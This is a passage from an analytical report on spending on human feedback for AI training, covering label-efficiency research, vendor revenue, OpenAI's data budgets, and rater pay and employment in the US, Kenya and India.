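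Collecting fresh labels as the model changes also helps. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) repeated the whole RLHF cycle four times with a small language model, using simulated labels on 1,000 instructions each time. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, especially when the reward model trained on all the labels so far instead of only the latest ones. A little remained after four rounds in every design tested.

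In these experiments, the simulated rater's preferences are correct by definition. With real people, more labels from the same 20 raters make the reward model better at predicting what those 20 prefer, but don't make those raters more representative of the final model's users. A developer could therefore eliminate over-optimisation as these studies measure it and still have a model that suits its raters much better than its users.

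### What the savings could pay for

One remedy is a stratified sample, in which the developer divides the population into groups and recruits a set number of people from each. This needn't be expensive. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or about £16,000 for all 1,500 people before recruitment fees and software, which is a small fraction of what the developer in the budget example saves. Their simulation suggests that representative groups usually choose better than small or narrow ones, but it didn't involve training. Lambert lists the minimum number of people needed to represent a population as an open question.

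A second use of the money is to have several people label the same answer, which shows where they disagree. Ali and colleagues tested different ways of combining such ratings. About three people rated each answer on a five-point scale, and their ratings differed about 85% of the time. The table shows how much toxicity fell under each method, compared with the untrained models.

| Ratings used in training | Fall in toxicity, in percentage points |
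|---|---|
| Every rating | 24.2 |
| The average for each answer | 22.9 |
| The majority's rating | 15.8 |
| One rating per answer, chosen at random | 14.6 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 3.9 |

Keeping every rating also gave the models more data, which could explain part of the advantage of doing so. But averaging reduced each answer to one rating and worked nearly as well, so the information that majority voting discards was probably useful. The experiment doesn't show whether spending the same money on single ratings of three times as many answers would have worked better. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a theoretical result that, under certain assumptions, labelling more items can be the better use of a large budget.

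The case for overlapping labels is stronger when the developer is comparing finished models. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations that telling two models apart on one common measure took at least 25 raters for each of 1,000 items. Those 25,000 labels are more than the developer's whole training budget would cover after the cut. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters per item for the DICES data rose from 40 to 100 once it accounted for each rater's habits. The savings could also fund audits of whether the finished model serves some groups of users worse than others.

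A developer could also look for disagreement among raters. Google DeepMind's algorithm doesn't do this, because its ensemble measures uncertainty about the raters' average choice. Once all its networks predict a 70/30 split, the algorithm treats the question as settled, even if the split follows religion or politics. It would need separate predictions for each group to find such divisions.

When Zhang and colleagues asked a single model to write four answers that "represent diverse values", the share of sets with at least one answer expressing traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and standard training methods became better at learning different groups' preferences. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (van der Meer, Falk and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that chooses which rater to ask as well as which item to label. Across seven subjective tasks, the method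 captured the range of opinion with less data, but only with a large and diverse pool of raters, so a developer that had already cut its pool to a few specialists couldn't use it.

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also chose raters and conversations together, and did better than methods that chose only one or neither. But it chose raters to estimate a single reward as accurately as possible, which could mean asking minorities less often. Nobody appears to have published a fuller test, which would combine online training with labels from a stratified sample of real people and measure separately how well the resulting model serves each group.

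## Market data on what developers spend

AI feedback has been able to replace many human labels since 2022, but developers' spending on human feedback has risen. OpenAI planned to spend about twice as much on data in 2025 as in 2024. AI developers paid the vendor Mercor more in the first half of 2026 than all its customers combined paid in all of 2025. Most of these figures come from leaked documents and fundraising material, and they cover everything developers buy from vendors, including rubrics and RL environments. They are weak evidence about why spending rose, though they are good evidence that it did.

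### OpenAI's forecasts for data

PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* says OpenAI expected to spend $500 million on acquiring training data "this year", tapering to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade. "This year" is probably 2024, because the article starts from annual revenue of about $4 billion, which is close to OpenAI's $3.7 billion in 2024 and far below its $13.1 billion in 2025.

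By the autumn of 2025, however, OpenAI planned to increase its spending on experts and RL environments from about $1 billion in 2025 to $8 billion by 2030, according to ForkLog's *Office AI*, which draws on The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Developing AI ‘Co-Workers’*. That would require growth of about 52% a year.

OpenAI's new forecast for data spending in 2030 is 40 times its old one for the late 2020s. Its plans for compute grew only roughly five- to sevenfold, so it seems to have changed its mind about data in particular. In 2024 it planned to spend $200 billion through the end of the decade, with 60% to 80% of that going to training and running models. A company presentation from July 2026 put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

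Some of the 40-fold difference is probably because the forecasts cover different things. The first was for acquiring training data, which could include licences for existing text. The second was for experts and RL environments, and part of the cost of an environment goes to programmers who build imitation websites rather than judge answers.

Both figures are also plans, and OpenAI went from expecting a 60% fall to expecting an eightfold rise in about a year, so the $8 billion is a poor guide to what it will spend in 2030. No 2026 revision of the $8 billion figure appears to be public, although OpenAI has repeatedly revised its other forecasts. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports an early 2026 update that put training costs at $32 billion for the year and nearly $440 billion through 2030.

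### Mercor's revenue

Vendors' revenue figures are better evidence than forecasts because they show what developers have already agreed to pay. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts Mercor's gross revenue (everything customers pay, including what Mercor passes on to raters) at $614 million for the first half of 2026. About 91% of it, or $559 million, came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

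The Information reported that Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than in all of 2025, which puts 2025 revenue at $361 million and means that average monthly revenue rose about 3.4-fold. Secondary reports have misstated this comparison. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, gives the growth as 70% year on year, which would mean Mercor earned $361 million in the first half of 2025 alone, a rate of $722 million a year. But Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced in September 2025 that the company had just reached a rate of $500 million a year.

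Some of the extra money reached raters, who as a group earned more from Mercor in the six months than in all of 2025. 茄子 reports that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be about $409 million for the six months, or $15.7 million a week. That fits a disclosure by Mercor, described in *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026), that it paid contractors more than $14 million a week in May. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The 2025 margin puts that year's direct costs, including contractor pay, at about $264 million.

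The share of spending that reaches raters may fall. Mercor forecasts a gross margin of 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. At 56%, raters would receive at most 44 cents of each dollar, compared with about 67 cents now. Developers could then spend 50% more through Mercor without raters receiving any more in total. Some of the wider margin might come from selling more software and less human work, but the effect on raters would be similar.

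Mercor also forecasts that foundation-model companies will supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030. That still allows for much higher spending by developers, because Mercor expects its total revenue to reach nearly $69 billion, with 57% coming from the large firms in the Fortune 2000. A third of that total would be $23 billion, about 20 times what developers now pay Mercor in a year and nearly three times what OpenAI planned to spend on experts and environments from all its suppliers.

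Mercor showed these forecasts to potential investors and would need 56 times its current revenue to meet them. Foody (2026), *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, announces that the company has raised $750 million and argues that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as models become more capable. Perhaps it does, but Foody offers no measurements of demand, and his company sells that knowledge.

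### Revenue at other vendors

The other large vendors publish less. The table combines Mercor's figures with those in *Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025), written for the technology site The Verge. A run rate is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Vendor | Period | Revenue before rater pay | Left after direct costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | 2025 | $361 million | $98 million |
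| Mercor | First half of 2026 | $614 million | $205 million |
| Surge AI | 2024 | Over $1 billion | No figure |
| Scale AI | 2024 | $870 million | No figure |
| Scale AI | 2025 (forecast) | $2 billion | No figure |
| Handshake AI | November 2025 (run rate) | $150 million | No figure |

The revenue figures for Surge, Scale and Handshake probably include what those companies pay raters, but Dzieza and Field don't state this. They give no revenue for Turing, another large vendor, though they report that demand for its services rose sharply in 2025. Scale's total also includes a business that builds AI applications. Scale said that this business and its data business each bring in "nine figures", which would put the two together below $2 billion.

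Sacra's *Mercor* estimates that Mercor's run rate reached $3 billion in October 2026, three times Surge's revenue for 2024. The comparison is unfair to Surge because it sets one very good month for Mercor against a full year two years earlier. Run rates make any fast-growing company look bigger than its actual revenue does. Mercor's run rate was $2 billion in June 2026, according to Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, while doubling its actual revenue for the first half gives only $1.2 billion.

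Adding vendors' revenues together can also count the same money twice. In early 2024, Scale asked Mercor to find 1,200 software engineers for its projects. A developer's payment to Scale for those engineers would appear in Scale's revenue, and the part Scale passed on would appear again in Mercor's. Growth at one vendor may also be business that another lost. Demand for Handshake's services tripled overnight after Meta bought 49% of Scale and rival developers took their work elsewhere.

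Dzieza and Field say there are no good statistics on the whole market, but they report rough estimates from investors and industry insiders of over $10 billion in 2025, the vast majority of it from about five companies. This total is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Mercor's revenue for 2025, Scale's forecast and Handshake's run rate add up to about $2.5 billion, and Surge would bring the total to $3.5 billion if its revenue stayed at the 2024 level. The remaining $6.5 billion would have to come from growth at Surge, from Turing and dozens of smaller vendors, or from raters whom developers hire directly. If five companies spent most of the $10 billion, they would also average nearly $2 billion each, about twice what OpenAI planned. The estimate could still be right if other developers spend much more than OpenAI.

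### Data compared with compute

OpenAI's research and development spending is a firmer figure to compare its data budget with. Zitron reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that audited documents he obtained put it at $7.81 billion in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025. His summary has no separate line for data. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion of the 2025 total, most likely for training models.

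The table compares these amounts with the planned data budgets. Its total of about $20.6 billion for 2026 to 2030 is based on the assumption that data spending grows at a steady rate from $1 billion in 2025 to $8 billion in 2030.

| Period | Data budget | Compared with | Data as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.5 billion | All research and development, $7.81 billion | 6.4% |
| 2025 | $1 billion | All research and development, $19.18 billion | 5.2% |
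| 2025 | $1 billion | Research payments to Microsoft, $10.59 billion | 9.4% |
| 2026 to 2030 | $20.6 billion | Forecast training costs, $440 billion | 4.7% |
| 2026 to 2030 | $20.6 billion | Forecast compute and infrastructure, $856 billion | 2.4% |

These shares are rough because each one compares a forecast for data with a cost from another document. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025) reports that, at about the time of the $1 billion data plan, OpenAI expected to spend over $9 billion on training in 2025. Data would therefore have cost about a ninth as much as training.

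Anthropic's spending on compute is easier to establish than its spending on raters. Its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing showed $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Compute is the company's largest operating expense and cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter alone (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). For data, the most specific public figure appears to be a rumour ForkLog reported in 2025, that Anthropic might spend up to $1 billion over the following year on virtual applications for training. If Anthropic had spent all of it in the first half of 2026, it would have come to 11% of the compute bill, not counting spending on comparisons and rubrics.

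The economics section assumed that labels were 1% of the cost of developing a model. At OpenAI, all data together may be closer to 5%, which is still small enough for Marshall's argument about plasterers to apply. Halving the data budget in 2025 would have cut OpenAI's research and development costs by 2.6%. Comparisons are only part of that budget, so making them 90% cheaper would save less than 5% of research and development costs.

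A developer this rich can also pay for more oversight without waiting for cheaper labels. Another $100 million of human checking would have added about half a percent to OpenAI's 2025 research and development spending.

### Why a rising total doesn't reveal the elasticity

These figures are not enough to conclude that the Jevons effect is at work, as a calculation with OpenAI's numbers shows.

Suppose that AI feedback and better methods cut the price of a given amount of learning by 90% between 2024 and 2025. With a constant elasticity η, spending would be multiplied by

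10^(η − 1).

OpenAI's data budget doubled, which implies an elasticity of 1.3, so demand looks elastic.

But OpenAI's spending on research and development rose about 2.5-fold over the same period. Had the data budget grown at that rate without a price cut, it would have reached $1.23 billion. The planned $1 billion is 19% less, which implies an elasticity of 0.91, so on this assumption the price cut appears to have reduced spending. If the price had only halved, the earlier estimate would be 2.0 and this one 0.7. Whether OpenAI's demand looks elastic depends on what it would have spent without the price cut, which nobody knows.

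The 90% price cut is also hypothetical. Asghari and colleagues published their tenfold saving only in 2026. Developers may have had similar methods privately, but the growth in spending during 2024 and 2025 mostly shows what happened when AI feedback could replace human labels. It is not yet evidence of how a tenfold gain in label efficiency would affect spending.

Much of the rise could come from developers having more money to spend. OpenAI's revenue grew 3.5-fold between 2024 and 2025, and investors have let it spend far more than it earns. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company's spending accelerated sharply in the second half of 2026. A company with that much money may buy more of everything, including labels, regardless of how the price of labels has changed.

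Developers are also buying feedback on tasks that earlier models couldn't attempt. Software engineering is the largest field, followed by finance and consulting, and one vendor told Dzieza and Field of a request for woodworking. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told them that models would need less human data as they improved if they generalised as well as developers hope. He sees the opposite happening, because the improvements come from datasets made for increasingly specific uses. If he is right, a developer could need fewer labels for each task it already trains on and still spend more each year as it adds new tasks.

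The shift from comparisons to rubrics and RL environments may be the most important explanation, because it can hide a large fall in labelling. People in the industry told Dzieza and Field that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run, and that a single rubric often takes ten hours or more. At $120 an hour, the earlier figure for an expert's time with overhead, 100,000 rubrics at ten hours each would cost $120 million. The developer in the budget example paid $1 million for 200,000 comparisons. If it also bought those rubrics, cutting comparisons by 90% would reduce its total data bill by less than 1%, and a 1% increase in rubrics would more than cancel the saving.

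OpenAI's $1 billion budget covers experts and environments together, so it can't show whether this has happened. Mercor's revenue can't either, because the company now sells environments as well as raters' time. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, which recreates business software for models to practise on.

The older kinds of work may be growing too. Edwin Chen, the head of Surge, told Dzieza and Field in 2025 that demand is "always increasing" and that new forms of training are almost complementary to the old ones. But he gave no quantities, so his statement is weak evidence against the idea that rubrics have merely replaced comparisons. He also sells both kinds of work, and he spoke before the latest results on label efficiency.

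Finally, developers may be paying more for each hour. If experts' pay rises, a data budget can grow while the number of hours falls, so higher total spending doesn't necessarily mean a larger workforce.

### Records that would separate the explanations

Another year of revenue figures wouldn't show how more efficient training changes what developers spend on human feedback. The most useful evidence would be one developer's monthly orders, with separate counts and prices for comparisons, rubrics and environment tasks, along with the date the developer adopted a more efficient training method.

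Suppose a developer that buys 200,000 comparisons for everyday conversation switches to a method that gets ten times as much from each label, and the price per label stays the same. If its order falls to 20,000, it had a fixed target. If the order falls to about 162,000, as in the earlier example with b at 0.1, the developer spent less but used most of the gain to improve its model. An order above 200,000 would be evidence for the Jevons effect.

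That reading works only if nothing else changed, so the developer's orders need a comparison group. For example, the developer might have switched to the new method for conversation in March and for coding in September. If its budget grew between those dates, it would probably have bought more of both, but the new method should have affected only the conversation orders. Subtracting the change in coding orders from the change in conversation orders would remove the effect of the larger budget, provided that both would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Counting only tasks the developer was already buying would remove the effect of new ones.

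A vendor could get cleaner evidence by discounting comparisons for randomly chosen projects. In the budget example, a price cut and an equal gain in label efficiency had the same effect on total spending, so the response to a discount would also help show how spending responds to more efficient labels. The vendor would need to watch for customers moving work from full-price projects to discounted ones, which would make demand look more elastic than it is. The trial would also have to last long enough for developers to change their plans, since researchers who have already designed a training run may not order more labels when the price drops.

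Counts of hours worked and of individual raters would show how the workforce changed. To show whether oversight improved, the records would also need to separate training work from testing of finished models, which is difficult when vendors sell both. Scale, for example, sells evaluations partly in the hope that a customer will find a weakness in its model and then buy training data to fix it.

Vendors must already have much of this information, because they bill for the work and pay the people who do it. But publishing it would be awkward. When a handful of developers supply 91% of a vendor's revenue, competitors could use even anonymous figures on orders for chemistry rubrics to infer what one of those developers plans to train next.

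## Data on pay and employment

Spending on human feedback is rising, but many raters still earn low wages. In a 2025 survey of American data workers, the median wage was $15 an hour. In Kenya and India, some people who label data full time earn less than $200 a month. In December 2026, vendors were offering a median of $90 an hour to people who could judge answers in mathematics and science.

### What vendors advertise

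*The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs compiles from vendors' own listings, covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. For roles open to US residents, the median in mathematics and science was $90 an hour. AfterQuery offered $114 and Invisible $37. The median for red teaming was also $90. At that rate, the $900,000 saving in the budget example would pay for 10,000 hours of red teaming, before the vendor's fee.

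Among US-open roles, the widest pay gap between vendors was in law, medicine and finance, where Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour, 12.5 times Volga Partners' $24. In the typical kind of work, the best-paying vendor offered 4.35 times as much as the worst. Part of the wider gap is probably because the category combines three professions, and a vendor hiring surgeons has to pay more than one hiring bookkeepers. But large gaps remain within each field, though some of the roles behind this table may not be open to US residents.

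| Field | Highest vendor median | Lowest vendor median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and accounting | $180 | $18 | 10 |
| Law | $141 | $20 | 7.1 |
| Medicine and nursing | $180 | $37 | 4.9 |
| Software and IT | $110 | $30 | 3.7 |

Advertised rates also don't measure earnings. The job board counts open listings, and a listing may lead to many hires or none. On its page for *AI Training Coding Jobs*, one role had been open for nine months, and 54 of the 350 roles gave no rate. The site may earn a commission when someone signs up with a vendor through its links, so it benefits if the work looks attractive, as do the vendors that write the listings.

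Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of $4 million a day, or about $133 each. The median pay on the board's front page, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, is $50 an hour across all countries. By a rough estimate, the average Mercor contractor would work less than three hours a day at that rate.

### What raters earn in the United States

Contracts are better evidence of pay than advertisements because they record what a company agreed to pay. Deel, which handles contracts and pay for companies that hire internationally, had more than 70,000 AI trainers on its platform in 2025, 58% of them in the US. *Teaching AI to think* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that 30.3% of these trainers earned $15 to $20 an hour, 19.1% earned $50 to $75, and 6.1% earned $100 or more, so at least a quarter earned $50 or more.

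Men in the US earned a median of $50 an hour on Deel and women $30. Cunningham attributes the gap to specialisation, since women hold 55% of psychologist roles but only 26% of mathematician roles. That can't be the whole explanation, because Deel's *State of Global Hiring Report* notes that women earn less even in psychology.

The $15 median comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers run between April and July 2025 by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and TechEquity, a campaign group. The two groups found respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Many respondents worked for Telus and GlobalLogic, vendors that supply raters to Google. These workers are a different group from the scientists on the rate card, and the survey shows how little some of the cheaper work pays.

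The median respondent had 29 paid hours a week, or $435 at $15 an hour. But 66% spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% received pay for that time. Three unpaid hours would reduce the effective wage to $13.59 an hour, and eight to $11.76.

Qualification tests lower the effective wage further, and 53% of respondents took them without pay. The reduction is largest when projects are short. Suppose a chemist spends three unpaid hours qualifying for a project that pays $90 an hour and ends after ten hours. The effective wage is $69. If the chemist had also taken two other unpaid three-hour tests that led to no work, it would be $47. Vendors that pay for assessments, as Mercor does in the listing described earlier, avoid some of this loss.

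Low pay and tight deadlines can also affect the labels. Of the 69% of respondents whose jobs set an expected time for each task, more than half thought it was often too short for accurate work. One Telus rater described having five paid minutes to check whether a video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also report that Google's raters used to skip specialised answers they weren't qualified to judge, but in late 2024 Google began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. Both practices save the developer money on each label but probably make the labels worse.

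### Contractors and employees

Independent contractors made up about a fifth of the survey's respondents. They earned a median of $20.50 an hour, compared with $21.00 for full-time employees and $14.60 for part-time employees, but US contractors have no right to a minimum wage, overtime pay or compensation for injuries at work. Among contractors, 56% received no pay for training, compared with 10% of full-time employees.

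Employees had little job security either. The median respondent had been in the job for a year. Vendors had suspended 31% of respondents at some point, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. One former rater for Outlier was suspended for three months, apparently because an automated system had flagged the account.

Raters in California have sued Scale and Surge, arguing that the companies wrongly treated them as contractors. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires member states to presume that people are employees if a platform directs and controls their work. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Such rules could make vendors pay for waiting time. Paying the $15 wage for eight hours of waiting on top of 29 hours of work would raise a vendor's wage bill for that rater by 28%. The vendor would then have a reason to keep fewer raters and give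 each of them steadier work. Its labels would also cost more, so developers would gain more from methods that need fewer labels.

### Pay in Kenya, India and the Philippines

Pay for the same task can differ widely between countries. *GENDIS* (2026), a study of YouTube comments about gender, hired three people in each of three countries to label comments from their own country. The daily rate was about $4.40 in India, $8.60 in Nigeria and $10.47 to $13.92 in Kenya. The researchers' institution set these rates by country and by the consultant's seniority.

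Several small surveys cover Kenya. In WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), 57 data workers reported their earnings from their main platform or employer in the previous month. Women averaged about $170 and men about $200. Most earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, but only two in ten men and no women earned enough to cover living expenses and the costs of self-employment, such as internet access and insurance. Women also averaged 20 hours of unpaid work a month.

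*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) found higher pay in a sample that included managers, but 42 of its 58 respondents earned $500 a month or less. The national average was $590. In a third survey, for *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), 27 of roughly 134 respondents earned less than $100 a month. Part-time work may explain some of the figures below $100.

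Sama, the largest employer with public figures, has more than 3,000 workers in Kenya. Fairwork (2025), a research project at the University of Oxford that scores companies on working conditions, reports that Sama raised its lowest Kenyan salary to about $238 a month in August 2025. Workers told Fairwork that they sometimes did compulsory tasks, such as correcting earlier work, outside paid hours, and Sama changed its overtime policy in response. As of October 2025, Sama gave no permanent contracts, even to people who had worked there for years.

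In India, ThePrint's *AI is creating lakhs of low-paying jobs in Gurugram, Noida* describes workers at Anolytics who earn 10,000 to 15,000 rupees a month, or about $110 to $165, with only Sundays off. For an eight-hour day, that is roughly 50 to 80 cents an hour. Another worker there earned 17,000 rupees a month, about $187, after four years. Workers at NextWealth, which runs offices in small towns, earn more, at $275 to $550 a month, according to The Star's *Rural India powers global AI models* (2026).

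There is less evidence on pay in the Philippines. Cunningham gives $15 an hour as an example of an annotator's pay there, the same as the US survey's median. Tech Edition's *AI trainers emerge as fastest growing cross border role in global hiring* reports that the highest median on Deel in the Asia-Pacific region was $25.20, in Singapore and New Zealand, so the Philippine median must be lower. These rates are for people with contracts on Deel, and local outsourcing companies may pay much less.

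Low monthly earnings can come from short hours as well as low rates. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) found that data workers spent an average of 12.3 hours a week on platforms, and that three quarters depended on the income to pay their bills.

### How many people do this work

No published figure counts everyone who worked as a rater in a particular week. The available counts measure different things.

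| Number | Who it includes |
|---|---|
| 30,000 | Contractors whom Mercor pays, August 2026 |
| Over 70,000 | AI trainers with a contract active on Deel at any time in 2025 |
| 50,000 | Indian freelance annotators on international platforms, estimate for 2024 |
| 20,000 | Full-time annotators in India, estimate for 2024 |
| At least 200,000 | Annotators in India's villages and small towns, estimate reported in February 2026 |

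Freelance platforms' headcounts may include people who have had no work for months, and Deel's count of 70,000 includes people whose contracts ended in January 2025. Adding the figures would also count some people more than once. In the US survey, 55% of respondents had at least one other job, and many Kenyan raters work for several platforms.

Deel's figures cover a small and unusually well-paid part of the workforce. They include about 1,200 people in Kenya (1.7% of the total), fewer than half as many as Sama employs there, and about 5,000 in India (7.2%). Scry AI, the American company that estimated that rural India has 200,000 such workers, thinks they make up about half of the world's data labellers. If so, most labelling jobs are in places that the American rate card hardly covers.

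The two Indian estimates for 2024 come from the staffing company TeamLease and add up to 70,000, about a third of Scry AI's figure for villages and small towns alone. The work may have grown quickly, or the two companies may define an annotator differently. Official statistics can't explain the gap because, as The Wire reports, India's labour survey uses a 2015 list of occupations that includes data entry clerks and photocopier operators but not people who label data for AI.

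### Has the expert premium grown?

Headlines suggest that the gap between experts' pay and other annotators' pay is widening. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites October 2026 advertisements offering up to $400 an hour to a civil rights attorney, $170 to a specialist in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers.

The best available comparison of generalist and expert pay is older data from HireArt, a recruitment company. Briefly's *AI model training needs are changing* summarises the data without dating it. Generalists in the US earned $12.50 to $15.50 an hour, and experts in law and engineering earned $80 to more than $150. Experts therefore earned at least five times as much as generalists, and sometimes more than ten times.

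The $400 offer is well above that range, but it is the top rate in one advertisement. On the December 2026 rate card, no vendor's median for law exceeded $141, which falls within HireArt's older range. The $90 median for mathematics and science is six times the survey's $15. So the premium was already large in HireArt's data, and there is no clear sign that it has since grown or shrunk.

Even a clear rise in advertised rates could be misleading, because the kinds of workers vendors seek keep changing. If vendors advertised for law graduates one year and experienced attorneys the next, the average rate for lawyers would rise even if pay for each group stayed the same. A better measure would track one vendor's rate for one kind of role from month to month. The job board could publish that, since it collects vendors' listings every hour.

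A sixfold premium is hard to justify for a developer that only wants comparisons. By the rule given earlier, an expert's advantage over guessing would have to be about 2.4 times a generalist's to be worth it, counting pay alone. If generalists were right 60% of the time, the expert would have to be right about 74% of the time, or 66% if both had overhead of $30 an hour. At Surge's $300 an hour, the expert would have to be right 95% of the time on pay alone, or 77% with overhead. Developers that pay such rates are probably buying rubrics and tasks more than comparisons.

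### Weaker demand or more applicants

Many raters complain that pay is falling, but no public data track pay for the same job long enough to confirm it. Two common explanations are that developers want less of the work and that more people want to do it, including professionals who have lost their jobs.

Weaker demand for raters and a larger supply of them would both lower pay, but total hours worked would fall with weaker demand and rise with a larger supply.

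Total demand seems to have grown. On Deel, the number of general AI trainers whom companies hired from abroad rose by 283% in 2025, from a small base, and Mercor paid raters more in total in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Data annotator ranks fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing American jobs, according to PYMNTS. Where American pay rates have fallen, the cause is therefore more likely to be extra supply than weaker demand. Bianet describes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees competing for this work. Some end up in ordinary rating jobs. One respondent to the US survey, who had a doctorate, said that raters got the same pay whatever they did.

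But a decline in simple comparison work might not show up in these figures, just as it might not show up in total spending. If that work is declining, laid-off professionals would be competing with generalists for less of it.

In Kenya both explanations seem to apply. WageIndicator reports that data work had become increasingly difficult to find because so many people had entered the field. More than 1,000 people then lost their jobs when one large client withdrew, and the survey took place at the peak of those layoffs. It would be hard to tell from the survey's pay figures how much each factor had hurt workers.

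Average pay can also fall without anyone taking a pay cut. Prasanto Roy, a technology policy adviser, told ThePrint that annotation was moving to smaller Indian cities, where people are more willing to accept low-skilled jobs. As these cities take a larger share of the work, the average falls.

Minimum wages make weak demand harder to see in US hourly rates. A Telus rater in Missouri earned $14 an hour when the state's minimum was $13.75. If demand fell, his employer could hardly pay him less, so it would have to offer him fewer tasks. The survey's median rater had 29 paid hours and spent another eight waiting unpaid. If nine of the paid hours became unpaid waiting, the hourly rate would still be $15, but the effective wage would fall from $11.76 to $8.11. Paid hours per rater would therefore be a better early warning of weak demand than the hourly rate.

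### Who would lose work if developers needed fewer labels

Generalists who compare chatbot answers are the most exposed to losing work, because the new training methods need fewer of their labels. At 29 hours a week, a rater works about 1,500 hours a year. The 200,000 labels in the budget example take 20,000 hours, which is a year's work for about 13 raters. If the developer cut its order to 20,000 labels, it would need one or two raters. If it kept buying labels until it had 162,000, it would need about 11.

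Some generalist work may last because models are poor at imitating ordinary people. Sarah Gumpinger, whose company trains an AI system to give students feedback, told Cunningham that her team sometimes hires 25 to 50 people to write sample answers for a single exercise. A model's answers were too predictable, even when her team asked it to make a student's mistakes. Experts' answers wouldn't be much use either, because the work calls for people at a student's level.

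The effect on low-wage countries would be more mixed. Much of the Indian work described above consists of drawing boxes around cars, drones and cats. A drop in demand for chatbot comparisons would not directly affect that work, but models that label images could.

Kenyan raters who work on chatbots could lose much of their price advantage. The Wire puts their typical pay at $2 an hour, less than a seventh of the US survey's median. If preparing the comparisons and checking the results costs another $10 an hour wherever the rater lives, a Kenyan rater costs the developer $12 an hour and an American $25, only about twice as much. As label efficiency rises, developers may spend more on preparing each comparison, and low wages would then matter less to them than accuracy.

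Local knowledge could protect some annotation jobs. Arvind Jha, who runs a technology company in India, told ThePrint that his team was recording and transcribing conversations in Maithili, an Indian language, for a large private client. More projects like that could become affordable if they needed fewer labels, and subject experts elsewhere couldn't do the work without knowing the language.

Experts lose work when a model learns their field, because developers retire tasks it can already solve. They earn more per hour than generalists, and those with another job would lose only a second income. But a laid-off lawyer who depends on the work could be in nearly as much difficulty as a generalist. Cunningham expects routine labelling to face the most pressure from automation and expert work to last longer. That is plausible, but the contract data are from 2025 and can't show whether it will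 happen.

A developer could also use part of its savings to pay the remaining raters more. In the budget example, 20,000 labels take 2,000 hours, so raising generalists' pay from $20 to $40 an hour would cost another $40,000, less than 5% of the $900,000 saved. But with so many people looking for work, the developer could probably fill those hours without raising pay.

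## Case reports of developers and vendors changing what they buy

In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed about 500 generalist raters and promised to expand its specialist team tenfold. This is the clearest public example of a developer choosing experts over generalists. Developers and vendors have made several other large cuts since 2024, but the loss of a customer explains most of them better than cheaper labelling does.

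### xAI's switch to specialists

xAI hires raters itself, so no vendor's troubles complicate the story. Its rivals typically rely on contractors from outside firms, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026).

xAI went on to hire experts from the start of 2026, recruiting accountants, finance experts, scientists and comedians to improve its chatbot, Grok. It also made more layoffs in early March, some of them outside the training team, and paused the hiring of specialists in June. Insiders told Bloomberg that the pause came because the human resources department had more applicants than it could process, and they didn't expect it to be permanent (Bhowmik, 2026, *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’*).

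If that is the real reason, xAI had plenty of experts who wanted the job but had trouble choosing among them. A developer comparing hourly rates could easily overlook that difficulty.

The team had "hundreds of experts" in June, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). That would be a tenfold increase only if xAI had started with fewer than a hundred. Even if the increase was smaller, the switch probably didn't save money. If an expert costs two and a half times as much as a generalist, 200 experts cost as much as the 500 generalists did, and the premium appears to be larger than that in the pay data above.

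### GlobalLogic and Scale AI

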